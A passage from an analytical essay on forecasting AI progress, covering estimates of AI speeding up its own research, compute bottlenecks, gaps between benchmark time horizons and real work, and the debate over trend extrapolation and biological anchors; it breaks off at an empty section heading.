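Cotra treats progress in capabilities as growth in effective compute. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so all the extra growth must come from algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to add one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, which is triple their earlier rate. If algorithms used to add two units and compute one, doubling the total to six requires algorithms to add five, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable and widens the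 range to 2 to 3, because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Her next assumption concerns how researchers find better algorithms. They need computing power to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour, L, and experiment compute, K, matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = √(L · K)

If K stays on its usual path, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. With an exponent of 0.7 on labour instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold increase in output takes 3.7 times the labour, and with an exponent of 0.3 it takes 21 times.

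Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. This raises her estimate from a range of 4 to 9 to roughly 10. For illustration, suppose that research output normally has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. Three months at 2.5 times the normal rate use up an extra four and a half months' worth of ideas, which raises the output needed by a further 30%. The labour required is then (2.5 × 1.3)², or about 10.6 times the normal amount. After six months at that rate, it is about 18 times. The estimate therefore depends on when AI began to speed up research, which the redactions also make hard to check.

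A tenfold gain here means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, talking and programming done in a day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this gain "serial labor acceleration" and describes even the fourfold gain that Anthropic suggested earlier in 2026 as very unlikely.

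Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, close to her figure. But that figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People may also have answered a narrower question, about how fast they do their own tasks. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

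### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra then argues that more capable models should speed researchers up further. If this effect compounds, she writes, naively extrapolating the acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) within a year.

A toy calculation gives a sense of how such a short date can arise. Suppose the past year contained a years' worth of progress at the old pace. That amount of progress used to take a years and has now taken one, so the time it takes has fallen by a factor of a. If every further block of the same size takes 1/a as long as the one before, the remaining blocks together take

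1/a + 1/a² + 1/a³ + … = 1/(a − 1) years

The curve is superexponential, and with a doubled pace it reaches infinity in one year.

| Pace compared with the baseline (a) | Time until the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.3 years |
| 1.4 | 2.5 years |
| 1.9 | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 6 months |

METR's informal range of 1.3 to 3 is enough to move the date from mid-2027 to early 2030. The calculation also assumes that one observed speed-up will repeat indefinitely at the same strength. A single change from a slower trend to a faster one can't establish that, because the data so far would look the same if progress continued at the faster rate without speeding up again.

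### A jump, a late arrival or a loop

Some of the acceleration may have been a one-off. Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger class of models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that if Anthropic had used more compute than its trend would predict, later models might return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump with no lasting change in the rate. But the unreleased models in METR's data continue to improve quickly after the jump, which rules out that simple version of the argument.

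They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph this way and found that progress after Mythos was 1.63 times as fast as before it, or 1.69 times with a ten-week delay for the model to affect research. In the toy calculation, a lasting speed-up of 1.63 gives a date 19 months away instead of 12. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled, which would be a sign of continuing acceleration. With so few models and such wide margins of error, the graph fits several of these accounts.

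Reinforcement learning could explain the acceleration without a feedback loop. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold increase in how fast the industry's best score is rising. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later.

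The 2024 acceleration came when AI agents were still too weak to do much research, so the slope can evidently double without AI doing much of the research. However, METR had considered causes other than AI and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, using evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

If the cause was a late boost from reinforcement learning, progress should now follow a new straight line, whereas a strong feedback loop would keep bending it upwards. In early December, Seth Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, that gap is roughly three months of progress. A commenter judged the new score to be on trend, which fits a straight line, but one model is too little evidence to show whether the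 line is bending.

### Experiments need compute

A researcher who can program an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. How much this limits the feedback loop depends on how well extra labour can substitute for computing power. Under Cotra's Cobb–Douglas rule, enough extra labour can always make up for limited compute, so it can produce any amount of progress. If the two are harder to substitute for each other, compute puts a ceiling on progress, however much labour is added.

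The table compares her rule with two versions of a standard alternative. In the alternative, research output is 1/((1 − w)/L + w) when experiment compute stays at its normal level, where L is labour as a multiple of normal and w is the weight on compute.

| Labour | Cobb–Douglas | Ceiling, w = ½ | Ceiling, w = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
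| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

With a weight of one half, algorithmic progress could at most double, so extra labour could not cause a 2.5-fold increase. With a weight of a quarter, a tenfold labour gain has almost the same effect as under Cobb–Douglas, but further labour gains soon add very little. It is hard to tell from data on today's speed-up whether the loop will continue or is close to its ceiling.

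Davidson (2026) reaches a similar view in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme form of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The findings don't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which extra labour can't provide.

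He was more impressed by how much research labour AI seems to have added for a fairly modest rise in its capability score. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but says it may or may not happen. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, although it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the gains extend to other research.

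### Ideas get harder to find

Even with enough compute for experiments, the loop slows to a stop if each improvement takes too much extra research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out when the loop would sustain itself. He holds the numbers of researchers and chips fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software.

In his model, AI's contribution to research depends on its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. For example, if AI does 90% of the tasks instantly and research needs every task in fixed proportions, research speeds up at most tenfold, even when people concentrate on the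 remaining 10%. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks, and the supply of automated researchers doesn't grow.

For efficiency, the test is

r_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

Tadepalli estimates that the natural logarithm of efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and, based on the growth of staff at AI companies, that the logarithm of research effort grows by 0.86, so r_E is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2^1.07, or about 2.1, times as efficient. AI must become at least twice as efficient to supply the labour for the next doubling, so the loop barely sustains itself. If r_E were 0.9, each doubling would supply too little labour for the next, and progress would slow.

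For capability, he uses METR's time horizons:

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · growth of research effort)

The horizon grows at g_h = 1.93 a year, and a fraction s = 0.46 of that growth comes from software. The parameter k = 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer, and it implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The parameter σ = 0.61 measures how easily progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another. Together, these values give a result of about 3.5, well above the 1 required for the loop.

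Tadepalli's estimate of k is questionable because it comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite. METR chose those tasks to measure AI over a wide range, and researchers may not divide their working hours in the same way. This flaw matters less than it might because efficiency is usually the tighter limit. When he drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges, efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws.

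Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. Those estimates disagree widely about how quickly AI becomes more efficient. One, based on the falling price of answering a fixed set of science questions, is 3.2 times per year, while another is about 9% per year. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another year of time-horizon measurements.

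The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which would make an explosion harder. It counts AI becoming better than any human at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency, though this could make an explosion easier. Real companies also keep buying chips and hiring people, so progress can accelerate for a time even if the loop could not sustain itself without the added chips and staff. METR's finding of a doubled pace is compatible with r_E above or below 1.

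AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility, after the company assessed the risk based on whether its models could automate research completely.

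## From benchmark tasks to real work

AI speeds up research only by doing work that researchers need, and the trend lines come from tests that differ from that work in known ways. An agent that passes a ten-hour test may still fail an ordinary ten-hour assignment. The translation premise, that progress on tests carries over to real work, can still hold if the relation between test performance and real performance stays stable.

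### How test tasks differ from jobs

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes five systematic differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to economise on a limited resource, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. If the task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster, for example, a program can time the result. An engineer at a trading firm would first have to find out whether anyone needs a faster tool, what else the change will break, and who has to approve the work.

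METR rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that success rose at a similar pace on both halves. That is mildly reassuring for forecasters, but even the messier tasks are scored automatically, so they only partly resemble real work.

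Jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular project. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on METR's own code than the outsiders it hired, so an agent that completes a ten-hour task on METR's scale might save an experienced employee only between half an hour and two hours. The measured times for short tasks also include overhead. In recordings that METR reviewed, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

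In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say that benchmark makers often calibrate their tests against earlier AI systems instead of people, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

Nobody has shown which of these differences matters most. Greenblatt thinks agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple task properties that would explain where agents do well and found little or no support for any of them, though its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and method. For now, a forecaster can't calculate from a job's description how much shorter an agent's horizon will be on that job.

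### Reliability and the length of a task

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how reliability falls as tasks get longer. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and one failure ruins the whole task. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

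where h is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance: a task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. The horizon for any other success rate p is h · log₂(1/p). The table compares this model with METR's logistic curve, using the average slope of 0.6.

| | Ord's model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.32 | 0.20 |
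| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Success on a task four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 23% |

tdko quotes METR's estimate of 25 minutes for GPT-5's 80% horizon, which is 0.18 times its 50% horizon. Ord's model predicts a ratio of 0.32, or 44 minutes. This gap is weaker evidence against Ord's model than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, and a few failures on very short tasks can pull the 80% figure down. Barry's alternative analysis roughly doubled METR's 80% horizons. Doubling GPT-5's 80% horizon would raise its ratio to 0.36, slightly above Ord's figure, if its 50% horizon stayed the same.

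Other results are harder to reconcile with a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, an agent with a 30-minute horizon should succeed at 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks, but Fithian found almost no difference in difficulty across that range. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that Opus 4.5 completed a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours.

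The simplest fix is to let the failure rate vary between tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.21, even though the agent follows Ord's rule exactly on each kind of task.

Either curve implies a wait of about two years between agents that complete week-long tasks half the time and agents that complete them 99% of the time. Under Ord's model, the more reliable agent would need a 50% horizon of about 69 weeks. That is 6.1 doublings beyond a one-week horizon, or 22 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling. METR's curve gives 7.7 doublings, or 28 months.

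Employers could use agents sooner where they can detect failures cheaply. An agent that succeeds half the time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But attempts at the same task are often not independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Someone also still has to recognise which attempt worked.

### Work that needs judgement

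In much of research, the difficult part is recognising good work. Designing evaluations is a task with no answer key, and none of those that models designed for METR's November 2026 update was good enough for METR to use. Kinniment and colleagues also had models score philosophical arguments, which has no answer key either, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people.

Still, the models had improved at designing evaluations. According to Faisal, every model had scored "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". That bar is apparently lower than the standard METR would require to use a design. METR's update has too few judgement tasks to estimate a doubling time for this kind of work.

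A pass mark can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* makes this argument about research ideas, which a person either accepts or rejects. Suppose the quality of a model's proposals follows a bell curve, and each new generation raises the average by one standard deviation. If the first generation's average is four standard deviations below the reviewer's threshold, the reviewer accepts about 1 proposal in 30,000. Over the next four generations, the rate rises to 1 in 740, 1 in 44, 1 in 6 and 1 in 2. A reviewer who reads 20 proposals from each generation would probably accept none from the first three, about three from the fourth and ten from the fifth. METR's result of no usable evaluations is therefore weak evidence of how many generations away a usable one is.

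### Agents inside OpenAI and Google

Company records show how well agents do tasks that staff want done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how its researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on the work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Its researchers evidently still find the agents useful, since some spend up to $23,000 a day on them.

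Naam bases his case against METR's chart on this post and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He puts the 80% horizon on internal work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives the same models horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Naam estimated these extrapolated horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure them. An error of five points in a score would change the horizon by about a factor of two. The nine-hour figure is still plausible, because dividing GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours by the usual factor of five gives about eight hours.

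A more dramatic comparison in the same article, between OpenAI's internal horizon and an estimated 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September, gives a ratio of 133. This comparison is less sound because an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally go with a 50% horizon of over 130 hours, more than three times what METR reported in November.

The internal figures may also measure time differently. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own staff would take, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's insiders and outsiders could reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly 2- to 7-fold.

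Naam's critics also note that some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible. Most tasks in METR's original suite are clearly possible, because people completed them, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a bug when the fault is in someone else's hardware. If 15% of assigned tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With METR's average slope, this would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only a third shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even an agent that completed every possible task would have no 80% horizon.

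The comparison is fairer at 50%, where such tasks matter less. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours. If the agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the horizon to compare this with is a working week, which is roughly 15 times longer. The difference between insiders' and outsiders' speeds could explain much of that gap. OpenAI's data establish that agents fail at a great deal of ordinary research work, but they don't establish that METR's horizons are 33 times too long, because the two figures measure task length differently and come from different kinds of task.

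The two companies may not represent the most capable agents. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, and he criticises it for not publishing comparable detail.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

Some tests of realistic work show very fast gains. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

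This rise multiplied the odds of success by 27 in about a year, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index went from about 150 to 174. If the freelance projects were one of the index's benchmarks, these figures would imply a slope of about 0.14, between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21. AI performance on freelance projects has therefore improved about as quickly, relative to the index, as performance on an ordinary benchmark. This is the best evidence that the trend extends to paid work, although freelance projects come with a written brief and much of an employee's work does not.

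*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), a much larger study, found slower gains. Experienced workers rated 41 language models' answers to more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, judging whether a manager could use each answer without edits. The study covers only tasks with a substantial text component where GPT-4 predicted that AI would save at least 10% of the time. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a 1.6-fold increase in the odds of success over 15 months.

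Yet the same study reports that the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's chart. Both results are correct, because length hardly affects success on these tasks. A task ten times as long has a success rate only 6.6 percentage points lower, so doubling the length lowers it by about two points, and a gain of ten points equals more than five doublings. On METR's curve, where success falls faster with length, the same rise from 60% to 70% would equal three-quarters of a doubling, and the doubling time would be 20 months.

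Time horizons lose their meaning when success falls this slowly with task length. The line Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models reaches 50% success at about 100 hours of work and 80% at less than three seconds. A short doubling time on realistic tasks therefore can't confirm METR's trend unless success falls with length much as it does on METR's tasks. Success rates are more informative. If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect leading models to do 88 to 97% of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030, and they regard that as a fast scenario.

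Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and reviewers apply the standard they would apply to a colleague. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A model could get that score without finishing any task, if every piece of work met about two-thirds of its requirements and a person had to repair all of it. In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and none met the standard for an employee.

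This result is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects. A client can reject poor projects and pay only for good ones, while an employer needs someone dependable across the whole job.

Other evidence concerns how much newer models help the people who use them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people each had eight hours of active working time to try to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measured actual research help without requiring the AI to finish anything alone. But running time is easy to measure automatically, so the pilot can't show whether newer models help as much with work that is harder to measure, such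 as choosing what to research.

### Constant and growing gaps

If AI's time horizon on real work stays a fixed factor shorter than on METR's tasks, AI reaches every milestone a fixed number of months later, as with computer use. Naam's 33-fold gap, even if it were entirely real, would equal about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay each milestone by 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or by about three years at seven months per doubling. That delay matters a great deal to someone planning a precaution, but the argument from the trend would still hold with later dates.

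A growing gap is a bigger problem, because no value on METR's chart could then serve as a threshold. If the real-work horizon doubles every seven months while METR's doubles every 3.6, the gap triples each year, from 33-fold to 100-fold and then to about 300-fold. A month-long horizon on METR's chart would correspond to a different real ability every year, so a forecaster would have to extend the real-work line itself. The table does this from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at 80% success, starting in late 2026 and ending at a working month.

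| Doubling time on real work | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (constant gap) | 33 | Summer 2029 |
| 7 months | 65 | Spring 2032 |
| 14 months | 130 | Autumn 2037 |

METR's benchmark line, starting from about nine hours at 80%, would get there in early 2028.

Naam believes the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts did, and by Faisal's account the gap roughly tripled. But METR's own line, which doubles every 3.6 months, would rise only 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap with that line would have grown only 2.2-fold even if OpenAI's internal horizon had not grown at all. The gap could have tripled only against a steeper forecast, such as the superexponential curve in AI 2027, so part of its growth reflects disagreement between forecasts.

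The internal line may also be too flat. As agents improve, researchers give them harder assignments of the same length, so the success rate can stay the same even as the agents get better. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by using the same kind of projects throughout, and AI progress on those projects has kept pace with progress on the benchmarks. METR has too few tasks that depend on judgement to tell whether the gap is constant for that kind of work. OpenAI could test this internally by giving every new model the same sample of past assignments, including the inference coding that agents usually fail.

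## Whether a trend without a known cause can be trusted

A stable gap between tests and real work helps a forecaster only if METR's line itself keeps rising. The evidence that it will is mostly the line's own past, and critics of extrapolation object that a past pattern gives no reason to expect more of the same. Written out, the forecaster's argument is:

1. The time horizon has doubled at a steady rate until now.
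2. Whatever made it double will keep working, with the same effect, until the date in question.
3. So the horizon will keep doubling at that rate until then.

The data show that the trend has held so far, but not that it will continue. A curve that follows the line until today and then goes flat fits the past equally well, so a closer fit can't establish that the trend will continue. For example, if a child is one metre tall at four and grows six centimetres a year until ten, the heights form a nearly perfect straight line. Extending that line makes the child more than three metres tall at forty. Nobody makes this forecast, because everyone knows that children stop growing.

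The second premise doesn't require knowing the cause, though. People correctly predicted the sunrise for thousands of years without knowing its cause, but they had a very long record and predicted only a little way beyond it. The less a forecaster knows about the cause, the more the forecast depends on how long the record is compared with the extrapolation.

### Moore's law and the time horizon

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades, and much of the reason is clear. Chip companies and their suppliers planned factories, machines and products around the expected pace, and sales of each generation of chips helped pay for the next.

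According to Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost per unit by about the same percentage. If the cut is 20% and total production doubles every year, costs fall by 20% a year. If production then slows and the total takes two years to double, costs fall by only about 11% a year. A forecaster who knew Wright's law could predict this change from the production figures, but would miss it by extrapolating the yearly cost trend alone.

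A well-understood trend can still change if its cause does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In about 2004 he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue at the same rate for decades after machines matched human intelligence, when AI could by then be designing chips thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the faster research was what would maintain that rate. Yudkowsky thought this treated the graph as the cause. In his view, human thinking had produced the trend, so replacing human researchers with AI should change it.

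The cause of the time-horizon trend is less well understood than that of Moore's law. Whitfill and colleagues tie the trend to computing power, and others credit reinforcement learning or, more recently, AI's own help with research. Another proposed explanation is growth in training data. As in Ord's model, one failure ruins the whole task, but the task is divided into subtasks instead of minutes. If a fraction P of subtasks is beyond the agent, its 50% horizon is about 0.69/P subtasks. An agent that can't do 2% of subtasks has a horizon of about 34 subtasks, and halving P doubles the horizon. More data reduces P because an agent does better on subtasks that resemble ones it has practised. If P falls in proportion to D^(−k), where D is the amount of relevant data, the horizon grows in proportion to D^k, so exponential growth in data produces exponential growth in horizons.

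This explanation yields predictions that the trend line alone doesn't. Suppose practice data has been growing tenfold a year while horizons have grown about sevenfold, which makes k about 0.85. If data growth fell to fourfold a year, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from about four months to seven. If it fell to 1.5-fold, the doubling time would be about two years. The explanation also implies that practice in software and mathematics, where computers can check any number of exercises, will carry over poorly to medicine or robotics.

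The explanation that training data drives the trend has gaps. Models do better on METR's tasks when they think for longer, which involves no new training data. Nobody has measured the amount of relevant data, and the power law is itself unexplained. Still, the explanation shows why the cause matters. The trend so far is compatible with either data or AI's help with research as the cause, but the line should flatten when practice data becomes scarce if data drives it, and steepen if AI's help with research does.

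The trend has already continued through a change of method, which counts in its favour. Growth before 2024 came largely from bigger pretraining runs, and much of the growth since then has come from reinforcement learning. The trend therefore doesn't seem to depend on any single method, although its slope changed when the method changed.

### Lines that people notice

METR's chart became famous partly because its line is so straight. This creates a selection problem, because people look at many charts and share the ones with a clear pattern.

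Suppose forecasters look at 1,000 trends, of which 200 have a stable cause and look straight. Of the other 800, a tenth look straight for a few years by luck. That makes 280 straight lines, 71% of which have a stable cause. If only 20 of the 1,000 had a stable cause, 118 would look straight. Only 17% of those would deserve any trust, even though their charts could look identical to the charts in the first case.

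Yudkowsky similarly complains that anyone looking back can search "a thousand possible trends" for one that continued and declare that events went as expected. In 2040 someone will no doubt say that everything since 2020 happened on trend, but we can't tell in advance which trend that person will choose.

Models released after people chose a trend line test it more fairly, because their results couldn't have influenced the choice. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran such a test in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it. They fitted a line to the horizons of leading models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the eight leading models that followed, up to April 2026. All eight were above the line. Their median horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one, a lead of about eight months at the recent rate of progress.

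A pattern that existed only by luck would probably have faded, and this one didn't. But the test doesn't confirm the line, because the slope was wrong. The eight models also came from a handful of companies in 14 months, so they aren't eight independent tests. If one new training method improved all of them, they are closer to a single unexpected result.

Malo and colleagues also extended two trend lines for task horizons forward from April 2026. The line fitted to models since 2023 reached a horizon of one working week around December 2026, and the line fitted to models since 2019 reached it in November 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and METR measured its horizon at about a working week, though on new tasks. The first line's date was about three months too late, and the second's was more than a year too late.

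### Yudkowsky and the biological anchors

The best-known dispute over forecasting AI's arrival by extrapolation predates METR's chart. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, that estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI". She based the amount needed on several biological comparisons, or "anchors", including the computing power of a human brain and all the computation in animal brains over evolution. She then extended trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to estimate when effective compute would reach each anchor, and took a weighted average. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

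In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky attacks the whole approach, mostly through imagined arguments with forecasters. He starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, which they did in 2008. Moravec had also estimated that the human brain runs at about that speed, so he expected human-level AI in about 2010. The computing trend held for two decades, but human-level AI did not arrive when he expected.

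Yudkowsky explains the failure by saying that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only for the first. He illustrates the problem with his joke "Moore's law of mad science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

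He also argues that the comparison with brains would fail if applied to energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected AGI to arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, and he sees no reason to think they use computation the way brains do.

Cotra's report allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the compute required halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that researchers look for different methods, which a steady fall in the compute needed by the current method can't represent. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computing power into much better results. A forecaster at the time couldn't have predicted today's training runs from a trend in how much compute those methods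 needed.

Only part of this criticism applies to time horizons. A horizon measures what AI can do, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess how computing power turns into ability. But the joke about mad science still applies, because METR's chart shows how fast horizons are growing, and nobody knows how long they would have to get for AI to be dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but defended the report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued the method for setting limits on the date of transformative AI. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he also objected that Yudkowsky made the report seem to assume that transformative AI would come from current machine-learning methods. His defence works only if the limits are sound. A bound based on current methods can show that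 transformative AI will probably be affordable by some date, but it can't exclude a cheaper method that arrives much earlier.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's report with later data. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. The main error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, lowered its rate further on her own judgement, and said that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. If AGI required 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in 2020, reaching that amount would take nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold.

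With the corrected rates, a later version of the model gives 2030. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, takes this as support for the method, since 2030 fits what forecasters now believe. But agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement with events. Forecasters have been able to check the model's growth rates against data, but not its anchors, because nobody yet knows how much compute AGI takes.

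Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He was right that 2052 was probably too late, and Alexander credits his reasoning that either deep learning would pay off sooner or researchers would find something better. But Alexander thinks there has been no change of method as large as Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky also suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stall at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have gone far beyond GPT-4, but with reinforcement learning and long reasoning added, so their progress doesn't show whether scaling alone would have stalled.

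Alexander's broader reply is to people who reject forecasts because they are uncertain. In what he calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", someone notes that no model is reliable and concludes that nothing unusual will happen soon. That conclusion is itself a forecast, and often a confident one. Someone who assumed AGI would arrive within 50 years but had no idea when, and so spread the probability evenly, would give it a 10% chance of arriving in the next five. A government that makes no preparations is acting as if the chance were lower, or has decided that 10% is acceptable.

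This reply means that a critic who rejects METR's trend line needs another basis for deciding how soon to act. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who never inferred safety from uncertainty. He advised people to adopt policies that would still work with no more than two years' warning.

### Aschenbrenner's forecasts two years on

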